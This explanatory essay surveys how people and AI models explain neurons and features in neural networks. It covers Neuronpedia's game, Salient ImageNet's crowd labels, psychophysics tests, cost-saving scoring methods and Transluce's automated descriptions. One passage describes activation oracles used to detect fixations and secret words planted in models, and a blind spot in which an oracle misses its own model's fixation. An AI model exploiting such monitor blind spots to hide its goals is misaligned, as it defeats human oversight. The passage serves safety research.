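In the beta version, players wrote over 3,000 explanations, cast over 500 votes and verified more than 2,000 explanations. More than half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. According to Lin, there were more than 10,000 explanations by the end, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. An update on Neuronpedia's funding page, which links to Lin's *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (2024), gives about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 verifications. The 20,000 may include explanations that players did not write.

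Half of the players' explanations beat GPT-4's, which is about what we would expect from two equally good explainers and a noisy score. The players also had some advantages. They could read GPT-4's explanation before writing their own, and reword it if it fell short. They could vote for GPT-4's explanation when they agreed with it, so they probably wrote new ones mostly where GPT-4 had done badly. On the other hand, every failed rewording may have counted as a loss for the players. A fairer test would give people and GPT-4 the same randomly chosen neurons and one attempt each.

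GPT-4 was also easy to beat. OpenAI conceded when it announced the method that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. The average score in that work, on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the game's model, was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and people's explanations scored low too. Huang and colleagues found that only about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

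Even a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model, GPT-3.5, write sentences containing things that fitted each explanation, and the neurons responded to only 64 per cent of those things. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for things the neurons did respond to, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50 per cent of these fitted the explanations. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to "days of the week" did not respond to a mention of Thursday but did respond to something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

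Among these 300 explanations, those with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), partly because all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to show much of a relation. The result is weaker evidence about whether an explanation that scores 0.5 is more accurate than one that scores 0.1, and most of the game's contests were probably between scores in that lower range.

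Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their explanations implied. If a group of neurons represents years, copying their activity from a sentence about 2000 into one about 2023 should change which year the model predicts next. They used the scores to choose neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. The game could not have revealed this, because its clues and score concerned only the text that goes into the model, not the neuron's effect on the output.

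In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of the neurons that OpenAI had scored on a mixture of top and random passages. The files list the five top passages first. A rule that used only this order and ignored the explanations achieved an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. So a score of 0.2 on that test does not show that an explanation contains any information about the neuron.

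Neuronpedia's game used only top passages, so this trick would not have worked there. Chen also found no proof that published rankings are wrong, and "beating GPT-4" is a claim about ranking, since both explanations are scored on the same passages. OpenAI found that people generally preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which gives such rankings some support. The players' wins are therefore probably some evidence, on average, of better explanations. But a player gets one result at a time, and the "shelled" neuron shows that a single win may go to the wrong explanation.

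### Objections, and what Lin said to them

Researchers and players raised most of the important objections within days of the launch, and Lin had anticipated several of them. One researcher called polysemantic neurons "a pretty insurmountable problem" for this kind of project, though not a fatal one, and asked for a button to mark a neuron as a mess. Skipping a neuron did not record that it was a mess. Lin considered adding the button and letting players vote for several explanations at once. He encouraged explanations containing "or", such as "cat or tomato or purple". Separate explanations would have been easier to read but split the vote.

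Others thought the neuron was the wrong thing to explain. Two neurons may be active on similar text but play different roles, depending on what they receive from earlier layers and pass on to later ones. Players couldn't see these inputs and outputs. Lin had listed explaining the wrong unit among the reasons the project might fail, and he responded by adding about 3,000 features from an early sparse autoencoder. But a feature's page had the same kind of clues as a neuron's, so the change didn't address the complaint about roles.

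Several players worried that seeing other people's explanations would bias their own, and one avoided looking at them until he had formed an opinion. A vote for an explanation that was already on the screen, with nothing else to compare it with, adds little independent support. Lin had shown the explanations to prevent near-duplicates. If "banana" and "bananas" were both on the list, they might split the vote and let "cherry" win. Lin agreed that hiding the explanations was worth trying, perhaps with software to merge similar ones.

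A visitor to the funding page liked the game enough to ask for a subscription, but couldn't see how naming neurons would make AI safer. He also asked why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already generated explanations, but they weren't very good, so people were needed. That was true in 2023, but it meant the game was needed only while automated explanations were poor, and they have since improved.

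Lin thought that data on how people found good explanations might be useful too. He suggested that players might one day identify a group of neurons for violent actions, so that developers could reduce the neurons' influence. He acknowledged that this might damage something else in the model.

### Fun against usefulness

Lin said one of the game's most significant flaws was the conflict between fun and usefulness. The maker of an ordinary game can change anything that bores or frustrates people, such as by generating thousands of very easy puzzles, but Lin had to use whatever neurons GPT-2 contained. He compared his game with *Wordle*, where winning feels fair because every puzzle has a definite solution. In Neuronpedia, there might be no right answer, or a player might find it and still lose to "the word 'time'".

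One newcomer nearly left at the first puzzle, wondering whether the words had anything in common. Nobody could have told him for certain that they did. Foldit could start beginners on levels with known targets, and Lin planned to do something similar with made-up puzzles but hadn't had time.

He could have made the game more satisfying by choosing neurons with clear meanings, but a language model can explain most of those without help, so they were likely to be the least useful to researchers. OpenAI found that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

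Lin was still optimistic that clever changes to the game could solve these problems, and he had some very involved players who would contribute even if the game was less engaging than *Zelda* or *Mario*. That fits the pattern in other crowd projects, where a committed minority does most of the work. The funder who gave the project its first $2,500 admired the website, but was unsure whether the game was fun enough to spread and even less sure whether it would help with AI safety.

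### Why the game closed

Lin ended the game in early 2024 and turned Neuronpedia into a research tool, with direction from the researcher Joseph Bloom. The stated reason was that the game served "one facet of a specific research question", while the website could help many researchers with different questions. Researchers now use it to look up features, steer models and draw circuit graphs.

The original question was whether human explanations, scored by a language model, could be used to train other models to explain neurons accurately. The players were therefore partly producing training data for models that could take over their task, like the Galaxy Zoo volunteers whose votes trained Zoobot. But Neuronpedia had only about 10,000 explanations, and half of them had scored no better than the ones GPT-4 had already produced.

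Money and time probably mattered too. Lin did all the programming, design and fundraising alone, working more than 70 hours a week. By 9 February 2024 he had spent all his grants and was paying the bills himself again. He asked for $250,000 to run the research tool for a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety, later gave him a year's funding.

The material was also growing far beyond what the players could cover. In early 2024, Bloom's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a model then five years old, added about 295,000 features to the site. Players had written their 10,000 or so explanations in roughly half a year. At that rate, they would have needed about 15 years to write one explanation for each new feature.

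## How well do paid crowds judge the features of image models?

Neuronpedia's players had to describe a neuron in words, and their descriptions were scored unreliably. Researchers who study image models have usually given crowds a simpler task. They pay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a few cents to look at some pictures and answer a multiple-choice question. The workers need little training, because most people can take in a row of photographs at a glance.

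The most useful result so far came from a search for features that a model uses for the wrong reasons. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) studied models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Photographs of sticking plasters often include fingers, so a model can learn to recognise a plaster partly by the finger it is on. Singla and Feizi call the finger a spurious feature of the class and the plaster a core feature.

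### Five pictures and a question

Each feature was a neuron near the end of ResNet-50, a widely used image model. The researchers chose a version whose training had included pictures altered to fool it, because its neurons tend to respond to things that people can recognise. There were 2,048 of these neurons, so they picked the five that contributed most to each class, measured by

importance = ā × w

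where ā is the neuron's average activation on the pictures that the model assigns to the class, and w is the weight that connects the neuron to the class's score. They did this for 232 classes, mostly ones on which ResNet-50 was unusually accurate or inaccurate, which gave 1,160 features to judge.

For each feature, a worker saw the five pictures that activated it most. Heatmaps marked in red the part of each picture that the neuron responded to, and a third row showed the pictures altered to exaggerate the feature. The altered pictures helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one case, the red area covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture made it clear that the neuron responded to the wires. The worker also saw the name of the class, with a definition and three ordinary photographs.

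The worker then said whether the red area was on the main object, another object or the background, and gave a reason. Five workers judged each feature. If most chose another object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

The researchers first defined a spurious feature as something that could be removed without changing what the object is. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without them. They had applied the definition correctly, so a larger crowd would have given the same unwanted answer. In the final version of the task, the researchers asked workers whether the feature was part of the object.

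205 workers gave 5,800 judgments at ten cents each, or $580 before Amazon's fees. They marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

### From five pictures to sixty-five

To test whether a model depends on a spurious feature, researchers need many pictures with that feature marked. Drawing the outlines by hand would have been expensive, so Singla and Feizi extended the workers' judgments automatically. For each feature, they selected the 65 training photographs of the class, out of roughly 1,300, that most activated the neuron. They used the neuron's heatmap to mark the relevant area in each one, which produced a collection of 52,521 pictures.

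The shortcut works only if the neuron responds to the same thing in all 65 pictures. To check this, the researchers showed workers the five pictures with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said yes. Workers didn't check the 55 pictures in between, though a neuron that responds to water at both ends of the range is unlikely to respond to something else in the middle.

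A later, stricter check found more failures. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to 260 pictures per feature and showed workers 15 of them, including the five with the lowest activations. Core features passed 96 per cent of the time and spurious ones 87 per cent, so about one spurious label in eight did not extend reliably to the larger set.

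### What the labels revealed

Singla and Feizi then tested ordinary models, without the special training, by adding noise to the marked areas:

noisy picture = x + σ(z × m)

Here x is the original picture, z is random noise, and m is the heatmap, which runs from 0 where the neuron does not respond to 1 where it responds most. The noise strength σ was usually 0.25, weak enough for a person to still see everything in the picture. If a model does not use the water behind a duck, adding noise to the water should change its answer little.

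An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4 per cent accuracy. Noise on any one of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core area, such as the duck's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. So the model was mostly recognising drakes by their surroundings, which its high accuracy had hidden. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

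The model depended on some spurious features much more than others. Adding noise to one lowered its accuracy on woks by 46 points, while adding noise to another lowered its accuracy on bullet trains by less than 2. The researchers needed the noise test to measure this dependence, because the workers could only tell them whether a feature was part of the object.

The extension by Singla and colleagues covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged another 3,840 features, bringing the total to 5,000. Of these, 630 features across 357 classes were spurious. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. These proportions were slightly lower than in the original 232 classes, which were not a random sample.

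The new study also corrected one of the original conclusions. Singla and Feizi had found that noise on spurious areas hurt four standard models about as much as noise on core areas, which suggested that the models did not distinguish between the two. But they had tested the two kinds of area on different pictures, and the heatmaps often overlapped, so "spurious" noise could cover part of the object. Singla and colleagues used the same pictures for both tests, enlarged the core area to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious.

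They summarised the result for each model as

RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

where C is the accuracy with noise outside the core area, S is the accuracy with noise on the core area, and a is the average of the two. The bottom of the formula is the largest gap that a model with that average could have, so a model gets no credit for merely tolerating noise. A score of 0 means that both kinds of noise hurt equally. For a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way, C was 52 per cent and S was 12 per cent, which gives a score of about 0.62.

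Across 42 existing models, convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) averaged 0.41 and transformers averaged 0.23. Most models therefore depend more on the object than on its surroundings. The crowd's labels were good enough to support a correct answer, but the first analysis of them was too crude.

Most crowd labels in interpretability are just stored in a database, but Singla and colleagues also used theirs to improve a model. During training, they added noise to the non-core areas of pictures in a random half of the batches and penalised the model for being sensitive to those areas. Accuracy with noise in the non-core areas rose from 52 to 64 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 75 per cent.

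### What a heatmap cannot mark

The workers could only judge features that a heatmap could highlight. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals such as gender or race, which have no single location in a picture. Reliance on such signals is among the faults that an auditor would most want to find. If a model that sorted job applicants' photographs relied on one of them, the red area might cover the applicant's face, and workers would correctly mark it as part of the main object.

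Looking at only five features per class probably also misses many spurious features, since these were more common among the fourth and fifth most important features than among the first three.

A correct label does not show whether the model should use the feature. One neuron's feature, probably mountains, is spurious for Alpine ibexes, skis and marmots but core for valleys and volcanoes, so a label applies only to a particular class. A spurious feature can also be good evidence. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick almost invisible behind its own flame. The flame is not part of the match, but a model should still use it to recognize the match. The workers judged whether features belonged to an object, so somebody else still had to decide which spurious features were faults.

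### Guessing which picture activates a unit

Researchers can also use a crowd to test how well people understand a feature, without asking them to name or judge it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this on a large scale to find out whether bigger models are easier to interpret. They might be, because a bigger model has more room to give each thing its own neuron, and models trained on more data make mistakes more like a person's.

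The researchers randomly picked about 84 units from each of nine models. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in every part of the picture. In each trial, a worker saw nine pictures on the right of the screen that activated the unit strongly and nine on the left that activated it weakly. Between them were two new pictures, and the worker had to choose the one that activated the unit more strongly. A worker who guessed would be right half the time. Every trial had a correct answer, which the researchers could find by running the model on both pictures.

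Workers did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones mixed with five obvious ones to catch people who weren't paying attention. Thirty people saw each unit. In some trials the reference pictures were photographs, and in others they were synthetic pictures generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million pictures, but people did no better with larger models or larger training sets. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and they did worse on two of the most recent designs. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every model the researchers tried them on.

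The 80 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the two new pictures were the most extreme in ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme pictures. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where pictures activate the unit more than 99 per cent of others do, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

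Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. A separate peak would have suggested that the strongest activations belonged to a distinct group of pictures, making the references misleading and the harder test unfair. More likely, people had learned what the extreme pictures had in common but little about the rest of the unit's behaviour.

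The study also gives an idea of how much crowd work goes to waste. The researchers restricted the task to experienced workers with good records. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, but only 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 10,600 of the 57,310 rejected responses came from people who were excluded only because they took part more than once. Most of the others came from people who failed the practice or attention trials, or answered suspiciously fast or slowly.

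They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or $3.50 per unit. Instead, they released their data so that others could develop an automatic measure that agrees with people's answers.

### Why the most active pictures are not enough

Many crowd studies of explanations show workers only the pictures that produce the strongest responses and ask whether a label fits them. Suppose a neuron responds only to dalmatians, and a collection has 10,000 photographs, ten of which show dalmatians. The neuron is labeled "animal", which fits 4,000 of the photographs. A worker who looks at the ten photographs with the strongest responses will find an animal in every one, so the label passes even though the neuron doesn't respond to the other 3,990 animal photographs.

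This check measures the label's recall but not its precision. Recall is perfect here because the label covers everything that activates the neuron, but precision is only ten in 4,000 because almost all the animal photographs leave the neuron inactive. Somebody has to look at those photographs to discover the low precision.

The check also misses weaker activity, so "red sports car" could pass as the label for a neuron that responds to all cars.

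*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across the whole collection. OpenAI's method uses the same coefficient, but with a simulator's predictions instead of people's judgments (1 if the concept is there, 0 if not).

If the neuron in the example is either on or off, "dalmatian" scores 1. "Dog" scores about 0.09 if a tenth of the photographs contain a dog, and "animal" scores 0.04. A check of only the ten pictures that activate the neuron most would have given all three labels a perfect score.

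The correlation is expensive to measure because workers must judge every picture. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers paid six cents, including fees, for a worker to check 15 pictures, or 0.4 cents per picture. With three workers per picture, testing one explanation of one neuron on 50,000 pictures costs $600. The researchers estimated that testing a few thousand neurons would cost about $1 million.

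### Choosing which pictures to show

Most concepts are too rare for the researchers to save money by checking only a random sample of pictures. Each ImageNet class makes up one picture in 1,000 of the collection they used, so a random sample of 180 pictures would contain no example of a given class about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers would then learn nothing about how the neuron responds to that class.

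*Beyond Top Activations* uses importance sampling, which picks informative pictures more often and then corrects for having done so. The most informative pictures are those that contribute most to the correlation, typically ones where the neuron is very active and the concept is present. The researchers know the activations, but not which pictures contain the concept, since that is what the workers are supposed to tell them. They get a rough guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits a picture. Four-fifths of the selection follows this guess, and the other fifth is random:

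q = 0.8 × q(SigLIP) + 0.2 × p

where p is the chance of picking a picture at random, q(SigLIP) is the chance based on the guess, and q is the chance actually used. Each picture then counts with a weight of p/q. If the guess makes a picture 100 times as likely to appear in the sample, it counts for a hundredth as much. Because q is never less than a fifth of p, no picture can have a weight above 5, which limits the damage when SigLIP misses something.

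*Beyond Top Activations* reports how much this helps when SigLIP is good or bad at recognising the concept. The researchers measured SigLIP's ability as the chance that it ranks a picture with the concept above one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The errors below are relative to the true correlation and are for samples of 180 pictures with perfectly accurate labels.

| SigLIP's ability | Neurons | Error, random sample | Error, guided sample |
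|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Bad guesses do no harm, but nearly all the benefit comes from concepts that SigLIP already recognises. The method therefore saves the most human work on concepts that software can already identify with little human help.

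### When most of the yes votes are wrong

Workers also make mistakes, and even a modest error rate is a serious problem when a concept is rare. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that Mechanical Turk workers answer wrongly about 23 per cent of the time. An earlier version put the rate at 13 per cent.

Suppose that 10 pictures out of 1,000 contain the concept. At the lower rate, one worker will correctly say yes to about 9 of the 10. The same worker will wrongly say yes to 13 per cent of the other 990, which is about 129 pictures. A majority vote of three people helps, but not enough:

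| | 13% error rate | 23% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One worker: correct yeses | 9 | 8 |
| One worker: wrong yeses | 129 | 228 |
| Majority of three: correct yeses | 10 | 9 |
| Majority of three: wrong yeses | 46 | 133 |
| Chance the concept is there if all three say yes | 75% | 27% |
| Chance the concept is there if two of three say yes | 6% | 3% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with how common the concept was to begin with. In terms of odds,

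odds after the votes = odds before × ((1 − η) / η)^(yeses − noes)

where η is the error rate. The odds before any votes are 1 to 99. At an error rate of 23 per cent, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same amount. Three yeses raise the odds to about 38 to 99, which is a probability of 27 per cent. Even four yeses in a row would only raise it to 56 per cent.

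A majority vote counts two yeses out of three as a definite yes, although at these rates the picture almost certainly does not contain the concept. The study's method, Bayesian rating aggregation, instead gives each picture the calculated probability that it contains the concept, rather than a 1 or a 0. A picture with three yeses then counts about eight times as much as one with two.

If a neuron were active on exactly those ten pictures and a label described it perfectly, their true correlation would be 1. At the 23 per cent error rate, the label would score only about 0.21 with majority votes and about 0.36 with Bayesian aggregation of the same votes. Even the higher score would make a perfect label look mediocre, and the only ways to raise it are to get more votes, better workers or a better idea in advance of which pictures contain the concept.

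The researchers can start from SigLIP's estimate of the chance that each picture contains the concept, instead of starting every picture at the same low probability. Three yes votes raise a starting estimate of 50 per cent to 97 per cent, but they raise one of 0.1 per cent to less than 4 per cent.

All of this assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and equally often on every picture. Neither assumption is quite true, because some pictures are harder than others. The researchers tried a version that allowed a different error rate for each picture and concept, but it did slightly worse, perhaps because even nine votes are too few to estimate each rate. No version can correct a mistake that most workers share, such as when Eyewire's novices thought the starburst cells ended earlier than they did.

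The same arithmetic applies to *Salient ImageNet*, where most features were core and wrong votes could make a core feature look spurious. If its workers had been wrong 23 per cent of the time, a majority of five would have been wrong on about 8 per cent of features, and roughly 90 of the 160 "spurious" features would really have been parts of the object. The true number is probably much lower, because those workers had to explain each judgment and, going by their pay, spent around 45 seconds on it. But nobody measured their error rate, so the total of 160 is less certain than cases like the drake, where the noise test supported the label.

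### What $2,160 bought

On a 2025 workshop poster, Oikarinen and colleagues reported that the two techniques together reduce the cost about 60-fold. In the latest version, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, they report a reduction of about 40-fold. Guided sampling reduces the number of pictures by a factor of 13, and Bayesian aggregation reduces the number of votes per picture by a factor of 3. This lowers the estimated cost of scoring 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 each.

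For that money, three workers checked 180 pictures for each explanation. The explanations came from five automated methods, each applied to 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B-16, a transformer. *Beyond Top Activations* gives these average correlations, with and without SigLIP's estimates as the starting point:

| Method | ResNet-50, votes only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, votes only | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
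|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

DnD and MAIA use large language models to write their explanations, but did no better than simpler methods that choose from a list of concepts. The researchers think this is partly because both focus on the pictures that cause the highest activations, which makes their explanations too specific. Linear Explanations, the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations, came first on both networks.

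Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the averages suggest. This version of the method uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so adding SigLIP's estimates to the votes could favour it. On ViT-B-16, it beat the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, by a statistically significant margin with those estimates (p = 0.004), but with the votes alone the margin could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.43). It came first either way, and even with the votes alone it beat the other three methods significantly on both networks.

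The scores are low. Noisy votes must explain some of this, since even the perfect label scored only 0.36, but they probably don't explain all of it. SigLIP's automatic scoring, which involves no workers, gave the best single-concept labels only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B-16. Some neurons have no good short label, such as one in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Others are easy to label, such as one in ViT-B-16 that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats and has a label that scored above 0.5.

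### Better workers or more of them

The workers often disagreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the main study, the crowd's kappa was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. It was 0.40 on a test set of ten neurons, for which the researchers had picked concepts with relatively clear definitions. Three of the researchers rated samples from the same test and reached a kappa of 0.77.

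Some of the disagreement came from the explanations. MAIA sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can look for in a picture. But the gap between the crowd and the researchers on the same ten neurons must come mostly from differences in knowledge or care. The workers had good records, with over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent. They earned five cents for 15 pictures. The estimated pay of $12 an hour is reasonable, but it assumes that they spent about one second on each picture.

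Careful workers may be much more useful than typical ones. If two people who are each wrong only 5 per cent of the time both say that a picture contains a concept found in 1 per cent of pictures, the chance that they are right is 78 per cent. The chance is lower when four typical workers all say yes. Nobody has tested whether training or slower work would make paid workers this accurate, although Eyewire's tutorials for starburst cells suggest that training can help a lot. For specialised concepts, *Beyond Top Activations* recommends recruiting experts, since a crowd of non-experts might favour simple labels over accurate ones.

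In the test with ten neurons, SigLIP's automatic scores were about as accurate as 100 human votes per explanation combined with SigLIP's estimates, or 800 human votes without them. The researchers recommend using SigLIP alone if the budget covers fewer than 100 votes per explanation, or about 40 cents. Between 100 and 1,000 votes, combining the votes with SigLIP's estimates works best. Above 1,000 votes, or about $4 per explanation, the votes work better alone, because there are enough of them to average out the noise and SigLIP's own mistakes start to matter more.

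Those thresholds come from ten ImageNet classes, such as particular animals and objects, which SigLIP probably recognises well. If SigLIP could not recognise a concept, its scores would help little and people would be useful at a much smaller budget. However, guided sampling would no longer make their work cheaper.

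## What is left for people when AI models write the explanations?

Lin's game needed players because GPT-4 was bad at explaining neurons. In October 2024, less than a year after he closed the game, the research group Transluce released machine-written explanations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model with the "John" neuron. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that these explanations scored slightly higher than a human expert's.

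### Twenty-five guesses

The method follows OpenAI's 2023 scheme, in which one model explains a neuron and a simulator tests the explanation, but here the explainer makes many attempts. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, reads 10 to 20 of the passages that activate the neuron most, with the active words marked. It writes a batch of explanations, each from a different selection of passages, and the method keeps the one that best helps the simulator predict the neuron's activity on other text.

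One neuron's top passages include a notice to American shareholders, a Russian answer about data sets, a bug report with the status "NOTABUG" and an Italian paragraph about black holes. The passages seem to have nothing in common except the letters "ab". The winning guess, which scored 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". The guess "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08.

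Making more guesses keeps raising the best score, but by less each time. Choi and colleagues therefore took the best of 50 guesses for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini on them. The best of 50 guesses from the trained model then scored about as well as the best of 150 from the untrained one. For the released database, the trained model made 25 guesses about each neuron's positive activations and 25 about its negative ones.

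The simulator also had to be cheap because it scored every guess. OpenAI's method had used a large general-purpose model, but Choi and colleagues trained a small one only to predict activations from an explanation. The whole job cost $21,125, or 4.6 cents per neuron, whereas Lin had paid 24 cents just to score one player's explanation.

### One expert and a hundred neurons

To compare the machine with a person, the researchers had four experts explain a few neurons each and chose the one whose explanations consistently scored highest. This expert, who was also one of the authors, then explained 100 randomly chosen neurons using the same set of passages as the machine. The expert could test drafts on the simulator and revise them, and wrote about three per neuron. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron.

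For each neuron, the researchers kept the best explanation from the machine and the best from the expert, and scored both on fresh passages. The machine's explanations averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. But the simulator used for scoring had been trained on explanations by a similar machine, so its scores might have been biased towards that style. When the researchers used a larger model without this training, the machine's explanations averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34, and the machine's scored higher on 65 neurons.

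The machine also had 25 guesses and the expert had three, which may explain some of the machine's lead. This difference would matter in a test of insight, but hardly matters to anyone who needs labels, because 25 machine guesses cost a few cents.

The scoring is a more serious problem. Each test set contained 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, so an overly broad explanation could still score well, as "the word 'cat'" did in Lin's game. Choi and colleagues later found that their users needed more precise descriptions that also say where a neuron is inactive. They also warn that a trained simulator may give high scores to wording that means little to a person. The comparison therefore shows that the machine was at least as good as one skilled person at writing explanations for a simulator to use. GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2024, so the expert would probably do worse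 against the models of late 2026.

### Agents that look for counterexamples

EleutherAI, which works on features from sparse autoencoders, made the scoring somewhat stricter, with two tests that need much less computing than a prediction for every token. In the "detection" test, a judge model reads an explanation and a few passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. The active passages come from all levels of the feature's activity, not just the top, and the rest are random passages that leave it inactive. In the "fuzzing" test, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether they are the words that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds a score for what happens when researchers change a feature's activity. This score covers the feature's effect on the model's output, which Lin's players never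 saw.

The inactive passages are still chosen at random, so counterexamples remain rare. Lin's players could write their own passages, and software agents can now do so too. *Automating interpretability with agents* requires an explanation to cover most of a feature's activity in one or two sentences and to pass "break testing", in which the agent tries edge cases and weaker activations. It uses explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software, as the standard to beat.

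Labels cost more when an AI model runs experiments to produce them. MAIA, an agent that labels neurons in image models, writes and runs its own code to test each neuron. An earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations* reports that this cost about $65 for 100 neurons in one model and $116 for 100 in another, including reruns for neurons that got no description the first time. That is 14 to 25 times what Transluce paid per neuron, and when a crowd judged the results, MAIA did no better than simpler methods.

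A newer approach, the activation oracle, does without a stored label for each feature. It is a language model trained to take in another model's activity and answer questions about it in plain English. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation more readily than its own, a weakness that could matter a good deal for safety. The pattern held in 20 further models, each with a secret word.

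Neither a human reader nor an oracle built from a different model would inherit a fixation from the model under study, and the oracle is probably the easier remedy.

### Testing image features without viewers

People's advantage as judges of image features has also shrunk. SigLIP can score explanations without any workers, and *Beyond Top Activations* reports that SigLIP's error is only about 15 per cent higher than the crowd study's. Even that small advantage depends on including SigLIP's own estimates, because the study's 540 votes per explanation would not have matched SigLIP's accuracy alone.

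The machine's share of the work also improves with each new model. With three workers and 200 pictures per neuron, replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, cut the error from 19.7 to 18.0 per cent without taking any more human time.

Some tests don't involve a label. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to look at example pictures and choose which of two new ones activated a unit more strongly. SigLIP's scores can't replace that test, because they need a description to match against. *AutoPsych* tries to automate psychophysics, which uses experiments to measure what people perceive. It treats human experiments as the gold standard but describes them as too hard to scale. It also criticizes earlier replacements built on language models for handling only concepts that can be put into words.

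### The labour sum

In the crowd study, a worker took about 15 seconds to check 15 pictures against a label, at a cost of six cents. If one worker spent that long on each of the 60 million features that Neuronpedia held in March 2025, then

60,000,000 × 15 seconds = 250,000 hours

or 125 working years of 2,000 hours. The cost would be $3.6 million. But a single glance by one worker, who may well be wrong, is not much of a test. The study's full test takes nine minutes of work and costs $2.16. Even that leaves a typical error of 20 to 25 per cent in the score.

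| Job, for 60 million features | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One worker checks 15 pictures | 125 working years | $3.6 million |
| Three workers each check 180 pictures | 4,500 working years | $130 million |
| One person writes a label in 3.6 minutes | 1,800 working years | $43 million |
| A machine writes and scores labels by Transluce's method | Almost none | $1.4 million to $2.8 million |

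The third row assumes pay of $12 an hour, which is far too low for an expert. The machine's range depends on whether a feature counts as one of Transluce's neurons or as half of one, because each neuron needed separate descriptions for positive and negative activity, while an autoencoder's features are never negative. None of the figures includes software, recruitment or rejected work, and Zimmermann and colleagues had to reject more than 40 per cent of their responses.

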